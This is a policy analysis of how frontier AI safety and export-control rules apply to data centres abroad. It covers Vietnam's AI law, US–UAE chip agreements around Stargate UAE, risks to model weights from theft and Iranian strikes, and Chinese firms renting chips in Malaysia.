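An American company that trained a model in a rented data centre near Hanoi would be a developer under Vietnamese law, even if it sold the model only outside Vietnam. The law applies to foreign organisations "involved in AI-related activities in Vietnam", and those activities include research and development. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes a model and has direct control over the methods, data or parameters.

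Being covered brings few duties, though. The provider has to classify a system, notify the ministry and obtain a conformity assessment, all before putting the system into service. The definition of a provider does not specify which country's market counts, but the law as a whole covers activities in Vietnam, and the company provides nothing there. These duties therefore probably do not apply. A few general ones remain:

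- The company must not develop AI for illegal purposes, break data or copyright law in training, or disable the human controls that the law requires.
- It is responsible for safety and for promptly finding and fixing incidents that could cause harm.
- It has to notify the authorities of a serious incident and suspend or recall the system if necessary.
- It has to give officials technical files, logs and training data when they examine its compliance.

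Vietnam's law is stronger than California's in one respect, because Vietnamese officials may inspect organisations involved in AI activities in the country. California's law gives the state documents but no power to inspect. However, a Vietnamese inspector would have almost no safety standard to apply to a training run, since the law does not require the company to measure whether the model is dangerous or to stop if it is.

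The duty to report incidents may also cover stolen weights. The law's definition of a serious incident includes events during a system's operation that cause, or are likely to cause, major harm to property or cybersecurity. Unlike the three American state laws, it does not require that someone be hurt first. A theft from a site running the finished model would probably count, but if thieves copied the weights during training, the company could argue that the system was not yet in operation.

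The law puts no comparable duties on a data center owner that supplies machines and power but has no control over the model, because such a company is not a developer, provider or deployer. The closest provision treats infrastructure that companies build as part of a "national AI infrastructure", which has to meet standards for safety, security and data protection. The article leaves the details of those standards to the government. If officials applied strict ones to foreign-owned sites, Vietnam could regulate the physical protection of model weights without regulating the models.

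Vietnam's law is less clear about internal use. A company becomes a deployer in Vietnam if an employee uses the model for work in Hanoi. If staff in San Francisco use the same model over a network, the computing happens in Vietnam but the users are in California, and the law does not specify which location counts. Californian law would cover the American lab's internal use either way.

### How much Vietnam borrowed from the EU

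Much of the Vietnamese law follows the EU AI Act closely. Both laws define a provider as whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, and a deployer as whoever uses one "under its authority" for non-personal purposes. Their definitions of an AI system are also very similar, but this is weaker evidence of EU influence because the EU took most of its definition from the OECD, whose members are mainly rich countries.

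| Subject | EU AI Act | Vietnam's law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Conformity assessment, risk management, logs, human oversight | Much the same |
| AI-generated media | Machine-readable marking and labels for deepfakes | Much the same |
| General-purpose models | Separate duties, stricter for models with systemic risk | No duties of their own |
| Research and development before release | Mostly excluded | Included |
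| Foreign companies | Covered if they sell in the EU, or if their system's output is used there | Covered if they are active in Vietnam |
| Damage from a high-risk system | No compensation rule of its own | The deployer pays even if it followed the rules, with some exceptions |

Vietnam copied the parts of the EU AI Act that treat AI as a product and require checks before use, but left out the chapter on general-purpose models. The Vietnamese law mentions such models only as something the state should help develop, including models for Vietnamese and ethnic-minority languages. The Brussels effect has reached Vietnam without the EU's duties on systemic risk, which are the most important part of the Act for a frontier developer.

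Vietnam's rule on compensation goes further than the EU Act. But the law also lets companies use results from a regulatory sandbox, a trial under official supervision, to seek an exemption from some of its obligations or a reduction in them. This option is not limited to small companies or low-risk systems, so how far it weakens the rules will depend on the officials who run the sandbox.

### What Vietnam offers investors

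Vietnam's AI law offers AI companies the highest incentives under the country's science, investment and technology laws, along with preferential tax and finance policies. It also creates a National AI Development Fund, which can pay for infrastructure, core technology and worker training. Members of officially recognised AI clusters get cheaper access to national computing infrastructure. Start-ups and smaller companies can receive computing vouchers and help with the cost of conformity assessments.

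Many of these benefits suit Vietnamese companies better than an American lab that needs a large data centre. Vietnam's 2023 telecommunications law matters more to foreign investors because it lets them own data centres outright. In 2025 the Emirati company G42 and Vietnamese partners, including the technology company FPT, proposed building up to $2 billion of data centres in Ho Chi Minh City. Vietnam is still a small host, so its AI law has not yet been tested by a foreign lab training a frontier model there.

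### Energy, industry and sovereignty, or model safety?

The conditions that the two countries attach to investment mostly concern energy, industry and sovereignty.

| Purpose | Brazil | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and water | Renewable or low-emission power and a strict water limit | "Green" AI as a general principle |
| Local industry | Research spending; import-duty relief only for goods with no Brazilian equivalent | Priority for domestic models, start-ups and core technology |
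| Sovereignty | A tenth of capacity for the home market | Important AI applications on an official list must run on national infrastructure |
| Model safety | Nothing in Redata; duties for developers in a pending bill | Duties for high-risk systems used in Vietnam; nothing specific to frontier models |

Neither Brazil nor Vietnam uses its incentives to bargain for safer models. Companies that ignore the conditions of Brazil's Redata scheme risk losing their tax relief. Vietnam does impose safety duties, but they come from a general law on AI and apply whether or not a company has invested in a data centre.

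There is a reasonable case for keeping AI safety rules separate from tax relief. Tax officials are badly placed to judge a model's dangerous capabilities, and a general AI law can also cover companies that never ask for tax relief. But that case depends on such a law being in force, and Brazil's is not. Brazil's tax regime would also suit a security condition well, because the suspended taxes convert to a zero rate only after the company has met its obligations. Congress could have required operators to protect the model weights held on their machines and made the zero rate depend on an audit.

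Brazil could direct some of the companies' 2% contributions to safety without a new law. The money has to go to research programmes that the government designates as priorities for the digital economy, and these could plausibly include testing AI models. If a 200-megawatt site cost as much as the first phase of Stargate UAE, and equipment made up 80% of that, it would contain roughly $6 billion of computing equipment. If all of the equipment qualified for relief, the site would owe about $120 million for research, slightly more than the IndiaAI Mission's budget for 2026–27.

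## What conditions came with frontier computing in the United Arab Emirates?

The conditions the United States attached to frontier computing in the UAE mostly aim to keep American chips away from China. No published condition requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, report an AI incident or follow a safety framework. The strictest terms came with export licences, and in July 2026 the US government stopped requiring licences for the main buyers. That year, Iranian strikes damaged data centres in the Gulf, and no agreement with a host government can remove the risk of such attacks.

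### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt data-centre cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI. It is the first foreign site in Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure programme. OpenAI says in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the cluster could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. The other partners are Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States.

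OpenAI will depend heavily on G42 in the UAE. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, expects G42 to own and run the data center buildings while American firms such as OpenAI and Oracle run the AI systems inside them. G42 probably owns the chips too, so OpenAI's model weights would be on G42's machines. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

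*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete and that G42's delayed 100-megawatt site in Ajman would follow. A year earlier, an Emirati investment chief had promised the first phase for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (The National, 2025). A delay of a few months is short for a project in a war zone. But finished buildings do not prove that chips are running inside them, and three weeks earlier Epoch AI still counted zero megawatts in service.

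OpenAI or G42 could use even this first phase to train a model that counts as frontier under California's law, which sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that 200 megawatts would power the equivalent of 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which could together perform about 5 × 10^20 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. A training run at a third of that speed would pass the threshold in about a week, or in two weeks with 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but slower. The leading labs' biggest runs probably need a larger site.

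The full campus would be five times as large as Stargate UAE. In October 2025 a G42 executive said the company was in deep discussions with other big American cloud companies about the remaining 4 gigawatts (Maccioni, 2025). Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) named Google and Microsoft among the companies in talks.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

The conditions began in April 2024, when Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its vice chair, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. American officials were worried about G42's past ties to Chinese companies such as Huawei, so Microsoft and G42 signed an agreement called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, which drafted it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

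Neither company has released the text. Chavez pieced together the main terms from public statements and press reports:

- G42 checks who its customers are and excludes Chinese entities.
- A joint committee is meant to meet every quarter to review compliance.
- Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it does not have to rely on Emirati courts.
- Microsoft has considered a "vault-within-a-vault", which would seal off the chips and model weights, physically and electronically, from the rest of G42's building.

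G42 also removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies and agreed to screen business partners against the US government's list of restricted parties, none of which the agreement required. These steps are the best evidence that a host company will change its behaviour to get American technology.

However, the agreement appears to cover only the cloud systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres. It does not cover Stargate UAE, which had no equivalent contract when Chavez wrote in October 2025.

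The only condition that mentions AI safety is a commitment by Microsoft and G42 to "world-leading standards in AI safety and security", reported in PR Newswire's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (2024). The agreement's promise to match US standards on "responsible AI" adds little, because the United States had no federal frontier safety standard to meet. Without the agreement's text, outsiders can't tell whether G42 has to test its models before release or has only made a general promise.

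### The 2025 framework and the chip licences

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a technology framework called the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the UAE committed to stringent measures to prevent chips from being resold or rerouted to buyers the United States has not approved. The governments also agreed to strengthen checks on customers, and they reserved the campus's computing for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for the chips.

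Under a preliminary version of the deal, the United States would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year, 100,000 of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. Chavez lists the licence terms that observers expected: no Chinese technology or staff, detailed logs, audits, and a right for American officials to inspect the sites. The inspection right would have helped fill the inspection gap in the AI safety laws. But by October 2025 negotiators had not settled the detailed security conditions, and the US government has not said whether later licences included inspections.

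The actual approvals were much smaller than the preliminary deal.

| Approved | Buyer | Quantity | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Microsoft | The equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in all under the Biden administration | None in detail; Microsoft describes strong cybersecurity and national-security terms |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | The equivalent of a further 60,400 A100s | None in detail; Microsoft describes "updated and stringent" safeguards |
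| November 2025 | G42 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" |

The A100 is a much older and weaker chip than the GB300, so G42's licence covered far more computing than all of Microsoft's approvals combined. The licence still covered only enough chips for a data centre of about 100 megawatts, half the size of Stargate UAE's first phase.

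The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* calls the requirements "rigorous" but does not spell them out, so the reports that G42 owes could be about where the chips are, who uses them or something else. The statement also approved the same quantity of chips for Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. Even supporters of the sales saw a problem with keeping the requirements secret. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo in favour of more Gulf partnerships, raised the idea of publishing them as part of a clear plan for future exports.

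### The July 2026 rule

The US government removed the licence requirement for the main buyers on 10 July 2026. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- all Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

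The main remaining condition is the time limit on G42 and Core42. Under the rule, both are expected to become American companies by the deadline, and if they do not, they will have to apply again to stay on the list. The rule does not define what makes a company American. The Emiratis have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

Everyone else in the UAE must still get a licence or ask to join the list. Officials judge each request on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of compliance. Anthropic is not on the list, although Microsoft uses its own machines in the UAE to serve Anthropic's models.

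The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that the chip exemption is conditional, although press coverage described the rule as a general exemption for the whole country. The difference matters to an ordinary Emirati company but matters little to G42 or OpenAI, the two companies most likely to handle frontier models there, because both are on the list of eligible companies.

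General export law still forbids sales to certain buyers and for certain uses, and the US keeps an export control officer in the country. The rule does not limit quantities, set requirements for how listed companies secure their sites, or address the models trained or run there.

### Do any of the conditions protect against dangerous models?

The conditions that are known address Chinese access far more than model safety.

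| Source of the condition | Is the text public? | Terms on China | Terms on model safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | No | Exclusion of Chinese customers | "Responsible AI", with no published detail |
| US–UAE framework, 2025 | Official summary | Pledges against diversion, checks on customers | None in the summary |
| Chip licences, 2024–25 | No | Limits on access to the chips | None known |
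| Export rule, July 2026 | Yes | General bans on certain buyers and uses | None |

This pattern follows from the purpose of export controls. The Commerce Department's export officials are responsible for where sensitive goods go, so they are satisfied if a chip stays in Abu Dhabi under an approved owner, whatever model it runs. Someone could train a dangerous model on that chip without breaking any published condition.

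This gap matters less for OpenAI, because California's law covers the company wherever it trains. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that the chips could let G42 train its own frontier models, and no binding rule would then make it publish a safety framework unless it sold the model in Europe or came under an American state law. G42 signed the voluntary Seoul commitments. American officials could have turned those promises into conditions while G42 still needed licences, but there is no sign that they did.

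### Binding the Gulf to American standards

Supporters of the deals assume that the Gulf states will build AI data centres anyway. They argue that the United States can build its own rules into American chips and cloud systems, whereas Huawei would bring Chinese influence. Chavez thinks the partnerships could become a model for "responsible U.S.-led AI development" if the United States keeps enough leverage and sets up proper oversight. The Middle East Institute's memo treats competition with China as a long contest that the side with the most computing will win, and argues that the United States should therefore add capacity in the Gulf to what it has at home.

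The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the July rule by citing the UAE's support in the war with Iran, its commitment to preventing diversion, and its promise to match its own projects with investment in American data centres.

G42's break with Huawei supports this side of the argument. But the standards that have spread so far concern security and China. Nobody has published evidence that the deals made any Emirati company test its models more carefully.

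The supporters' case also depends on American leverage lasting, and the July rule gave up much of it. When G42 needed a licence for each large order, American officials could refuse the next one. They can still let G42's exemption lapse in April 2027 or change the rule, but either would now mean a public break with a military partner.

### Conflicts of interest and weak enforcement

Critics of the deals doubt that the US government will enforce even the conditions on China. Just Security reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The chip approvals of November 2025 came after that purchase.

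The order of events doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the approvals. Just Security suggests other motives for the later easing, such as rewarding a vocal supporter in the war, and says the Commerce Department reportedly held back the 2025 approvals until the UAE fulfilled its investment pledges. Still, a conflict of interest can weaken enforcement even without a bargain. If G42 broke its terms, the officials deciding whether to punish it would answer to a president whose family does business with G42's owner.

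Chavez doubts the American government's capacity for oversight. No agency has the job of monitoring how companies use exported AI technology abroad, so the government mostly has to wait for a violation and then revoke a licence, which is costly and comes too late. Chavez also warns of "drift", where an operator might start with 100,000 licensed chips, then add a few thousand more, extra power and another building. Each step would look harmless, and no official would review the whole site. For the companies on the July list, even the individual steps no longer trigger a review.

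Just Security adds that the limits on remote use by Chinese companies came from licences, so they ended with the licences. The US has since introduced separate controls on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, which should close part of that gap.

Money may also give the host influence over the lab. In November 2026 OpenAI signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and funds from the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Chavez had warned a year earlier that American companies might change their positions on governance or human rights to keep Gulf funding. There is no public sign that OpenAI has done this, but a lab would find it harder to refuse an unwelcome request from its host if the host's country were also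 one of its main investors.

### Access to data and model weights

Model weights in a foreign data centre face risks from thieves and from the host government. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists foreign intelligence services, insiders and non-state groups as possible thieves, and adds that someone with hidden access could tamper with a model instead of copying it. It also notes that even friendly host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, such as India's power to order decryption.

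The company that runs the data center in Abu Dhabi is unusually close to the state, because the national security adviser controls it. Emirati officials might not need a court order to get access, though none of the critics discussed here alleges that they have sought access.

Microsoft's arrangement offers some protection against this, since its own staff run the systems and it can take disputes to arbitration in London. Arbitration works better for unpaid bills than for stolen model weights, because a payment cannot undo the copying. OpenAI's arrangement with G42 may have similar or better terms, but neither company has published them. According to Just Security, the July rule also made weights harder to protect, because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

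### The 2026 strikes

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, in retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes. AWS confirmed structural damage and power interruptions, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Six months later, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal, according to Reuters.

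Iran next named Stargate UAE as a target. In April its armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the site, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

Emirati officials responded with the plan, mentioned earlier, to split the 5-gigawatt campus into dispersed sites. Sources told Reuters that the protections under discussion included:

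- drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming
- blast-resistant concrete, with backup power and cooling
- underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's

The plan was not final, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. The sources expected the first phase to continue at its original site with some added protection, and only the later phases to spread out. If that happens, OpenAI's cluster will stay at the site Iran has already marked on a map.

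### What this means for a lab's promise to protect weights

If a missile strike destroyed Stargate UAE, OpenAI would lose computing and customers would lose service, but copies of the model weights would survive elsewhere. The danger of theft would come afterwards, when cameras and door locks had no power, emergency crews were in the building and contractors were removing broken machines. Encryption would protect a stolen disk as long as the keys were stored somewhere else.

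A simple formula shows how much dispersed sites, each with its own copy of the weights, add to the risk of theft. If each site has a probability p of losing its copy to a thief in a given year, and the risks are independent, the probability that at least one of n sites does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each site had an independent 1% risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 1% with one site, 4.9% with five and 9.6% with ten. In reality the risks differ between sites, and they aren't independent, because the same company would probably guard all the sites and a flaw in its methods could expose every copy of the weights at once. A lab can avoid much of the increase by keeping its newest weights at one well-protected site and running older models at the others.

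The Seoul commitments commit a lab to protecting its weights even when another company owns the building. To do that in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI needs to control who can physically access the machines, see the access logs in real time, and be able to quickly cut off the site and delete its copy of the weights. It also has to decide which models are too dangerous to send there. A host government can promise not to interfere, and G42 can promise to keep intruders out, but Brookings points out that no agreement with the host can guarantee that the building won't be destroyed.

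OpenAI's safety framework could state which of its models may run on machines that other companies own, and what an operator has to prove before it receives them. This would not require OpenAI to publish its contract with G42, and publishing the contract could help an attacker.

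## Has hosting abroad already been used to get round AI rules?

In one well-documented case, Chinese companies that could not import America's most advanced AI chips rented computing on them in Malaysian data centres. This got round US export controls, which had nothing to do with safety testing. The controls covered shipments of chips but not renting computing on them in another country. On 19 November 2026 a new US rule extended the controls to large-scale renting.

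### Why the controls did not cover renting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, began restricting advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. These controls cover the transfer of an item, so a seller needs a licence to ship a restricted chip to Shanghai. A customer in Shanghai can rent the same chip in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre state, without the chip being transferred to them.

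According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network falls outside the export regulations, and confirmed that view in 2014. A data centre could therefore sell computing to customers in a country even if shipping the machines there required a licence.

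In November 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the buyer itself is in Malaysia, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company could no longer buy the chips freely through a Malaysian subsidiary, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian or Singaporean owner.

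| Date | What BIS did | Chinese company's subsidiary buys chips in Malaysia | Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from another owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips for China | No general licence requirement | No licence |
| 17 November 2023 | Extended the restriction to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Licence | No licence |
| 13 May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Licence, though exporters had doubts | No licence |
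| 31 May 2026 | Confirmed the 2023 requirement | Licence | No licence |
| 19 November 2026 | Brought in the remote-access rule | Licence | Licence above a size threshold |

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying. Two days earlier, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

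This left exporters unsure about the older controls too. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 requirement on Chinese subsidiaries for the most powerful chips, so companies asked whether BIS had dropped both. The agency answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, that the 2023 requirement still applied. It added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had. The guidance did not restrict renting.

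By then BIS had started asking about remote users, but only in some licence applications. Under a January 2026 policy, applicants had to list remote users from China and seven other places and show that the buyer would screen out unauthorised users. These requirements had no effect where a data centre's owner didn't need a licence, as was usual in Malaysia.

Renting was lawful on Wiley's reading, but the legality of some past deals is now in dispute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the November rule's assertions about earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely "significant but contestable".

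### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule's two main parts affect Malaysia in different ways.

One part of the rule applies worldwide and concerns a data centre's customers. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. If a data centre takes on such customers after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator must get a licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these services outright. Data centres that already provided them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

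The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That equals 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The first phase of Stargate UAE would have the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. Running at a third of its top speed, a cluster at the threshold would need more than six years to reach the 10^26 operations at which California's safety law begins to apply, and nearly eight months to reach the EU's 10^25. BIS has therefore set the threshold far below what frontier training takes, and it covers inference as well. Morrison Foerster adds that data centres count together if they are linked closely enough to work as one.

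The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security.

The other part of the rule now requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Johor without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. If the American company then sold large amounts of computing to Chinese customers, the worldwide part of the rule would still apply.

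Brazil's place on the list complicates its offer to investors. Redata reduces the tax on servers, but a Brazilian operator now needs the US government's permission to import the most advanced chips inside them. The UAE has its own arrangement, and India is not among the five countries on the list.

BIS justified the rule partly by the danger that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, which are also among the main concerns of frontier safety laws. But the rule controls who gets computing power and does not require licence holders to test models for those dangers.

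The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for AI model weights. BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nothing changed in practice, but it would have given the US government some control over which models could be exported. A lab putting its newest weights in a Malaysian data centre no longer has to consider that classification.

### How much business was at stake

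About half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). That would be about 700 megawatts, three and a half times the first phase of Stargate UAE. Chinese developers probably rented less AI computing than this, because the data centres also run online shops and social media for Chinese companies, and some of that work needs no advanced chips.

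The estimate is hard to check because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose who uses them. It also did not require a licence to import AI chips. One of the few limits on Chinese customers came from Nvidia, which requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and keep Chinese business to no more than 49% of their services.

In a reported arrangement in Johor, several companies stood between the chips and their user. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The building belonged to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. The 2023 rule depended on the nationality of whoever received the chips, and Alibaba was only the reported user.

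American and Singaporean authorities are also investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which the company denies. Sending restricted chips to China without a licence would break the export rules, whereas renting them out in Malaysia used a gap in those rules. Only the renting is regulatory arbitrage, so the smuggling allegations are little evidence of whether companies will move to avoid a rule lawfully.

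### The effect on financing

Banks reacted before BIS published the rule. On 13 November, Teoh reported that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that bankers expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. YTL Power, which owns YTL's data-centre business, had lost RM5.5 billion that week, an eighth of its market value, as investors tried to work out how much it depended on Megaspeed.

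The rule was not the only reason for the fall, because a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had drawn attention to Megaspeed that same week. But the rule gave lenders a lasting reason for caution. In Mustaffa (2026), *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, the property consultant Samuel Tan said investors were still putting money into Johor, but more selectively, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding.

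A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project went further, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity that companies have signed up for in South-east Asia "may not happen". Some of that capacity might never have been built anyway. The source said operators reserve electricity early to fix the price, and may profit even if they later pay a penalty for not using it. Malaysia's 117 approved projects could together draw about 23,500 megawatts, nearly 17 times the capacity in Teoh's report, but only 55 of them are operating.

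Data centres matter a great deal to Malaysia's government. They rose from 0.4% of the investment it approved in 2021 to 43.9% in the first half of 2026. Malaysia also depends on both sides of the dispute. In the first nine months of 2026, American companies accounted for about RM60 billion of approved investment of all kinds, and Chinese companies for about RM38 billion.

### Malaysia's response

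After pressure from Washington, Malaysia had already tightened its rules in July 2025 by requiring a permit for American AI chips leaving the country. The requirement addressed smuggling but did not cover remote use of chips that stayed in Malaysia.

In November 2026, Malaysia's government changed its position on Speedmatrix within days. On the 10th, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia was not investigating the company because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had asked Malaysia to investigate. Two days later, AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that Johari could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres. On the 13th, the ministry denied that it had cleared Speedmatrix and said it was checking customs records. By the 19th, according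 to Reuters, Malaysia was investigating the company.

Johari had said only the day before that Malaysia had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports, so the change was probably due more to American pressure than to new facts.

On 18 November Johari also said that data centres should comply with the American rule, and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had communicated the requirements. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the ministry was asking American officials how the licences would work and what the rule meant for operators that sell services to third parties, which were the main questions for a hosting hub. Operators already had to follow the rule, although their government did not yet fully understand it.

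The US then put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's investment agency advised data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. The advice was not binding, but an operator that ignored it would risk its own access to American chips.

Johari has also proposed a law to monitor data centres. Companies planning to build one would have to disclose who will operate it, where it will be and how many AI chips they are bringing in. According to AsiaOne, they would not have to name their customers. Officials could use such a register to notice missing chips, but not to identify a Chinese company renting chips in a data centre. It would still give Malaysia a basic inventory of its AI computing, which none of the American safety laws requires.

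Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has resisted some American demands. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies be exported only to the United States, but would not agree to stop Chinese companies from investing and making chips for their own markets. Both statements concern chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the November rule covers chips entering data centres, so it is unclear how far Malaysia will help to enforce the limits on renting.

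Five days later Anwar called the restrictions "quite worrying" and asked two ministers to assess their impact. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that Malaysia was still negotiating with Washington and wanted South-east Asian governments to take a common position.

Malaysia does not appear to have loosened any rule to attract Chinese customers. It had never required import licences or the names of end users, and its later changes made the rules stricter. Chinese companies exploited a gap in American law without hosting countries competing to weaken their rules.

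### The effect on Chinese developers

Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

This forecast covers one company and assumes a complete loss of access. BIS may grant some licences, and existing services have until February to obtain one. American labs are also acting against distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the two measures as a combined threat to Chinese developers. If their releases slow in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown is due to the chip rule.

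### Why it worked, and whether safety rules are open to the same thing

The earlier test for when a company would gain by moving helps to explain the Malaysian case. Renting abroad was almost certain to avoid the control, because BIS had said in 2009 that the regulations did not cover it. The benefit was large, since Moonshot thinks it could lose half its pace without renting abroad. The extra costs were modest because the customers did not have to build anything or move their staff. They ran the risk that Washington would change the rule, which it later did.

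The case is good evidence that AI developers will use computers in another country when a rule depends on where the computers are and the advantage is big enough. It also shows that they can do this without moving their staff. A Chinese lab could keep its researchers in Beijing and rent machines in Johor, and an American lab could also rent machines abroad if a safety rule covered only computers in the United States.

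Companies can't avoid most frontier safety rules by hosting abroad, because those rules have never depended on where the computing happens. New York's are an exception. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to foreign subsidiaries three years before it extended them to remote users.

The reward for avoiding a safety rule is also much smaller. Even on the deliberately high estimate given earlier, a large lab spends $100 million a year on compliance, whereas Chinese companies were seeking something they could not otherwise buy enough of.

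These differences make companies less likely to host abroad to get round safety rules than to get round chip controls. But if they did, governments would find it harder to stop them, because the US government has advantages in controlling chips that no safety regulator has.

BIS can control the supply of AI chips because they are physical goods that depend on American technology and come from a few manufacturers. The November rule requires exporters, chip factories and data centres to check their customers, which gives BIS several chances to catch a violation. But a lab can skip a dangerous-capability test without buying anything, so no supplier can prevent it by refusing a sale.

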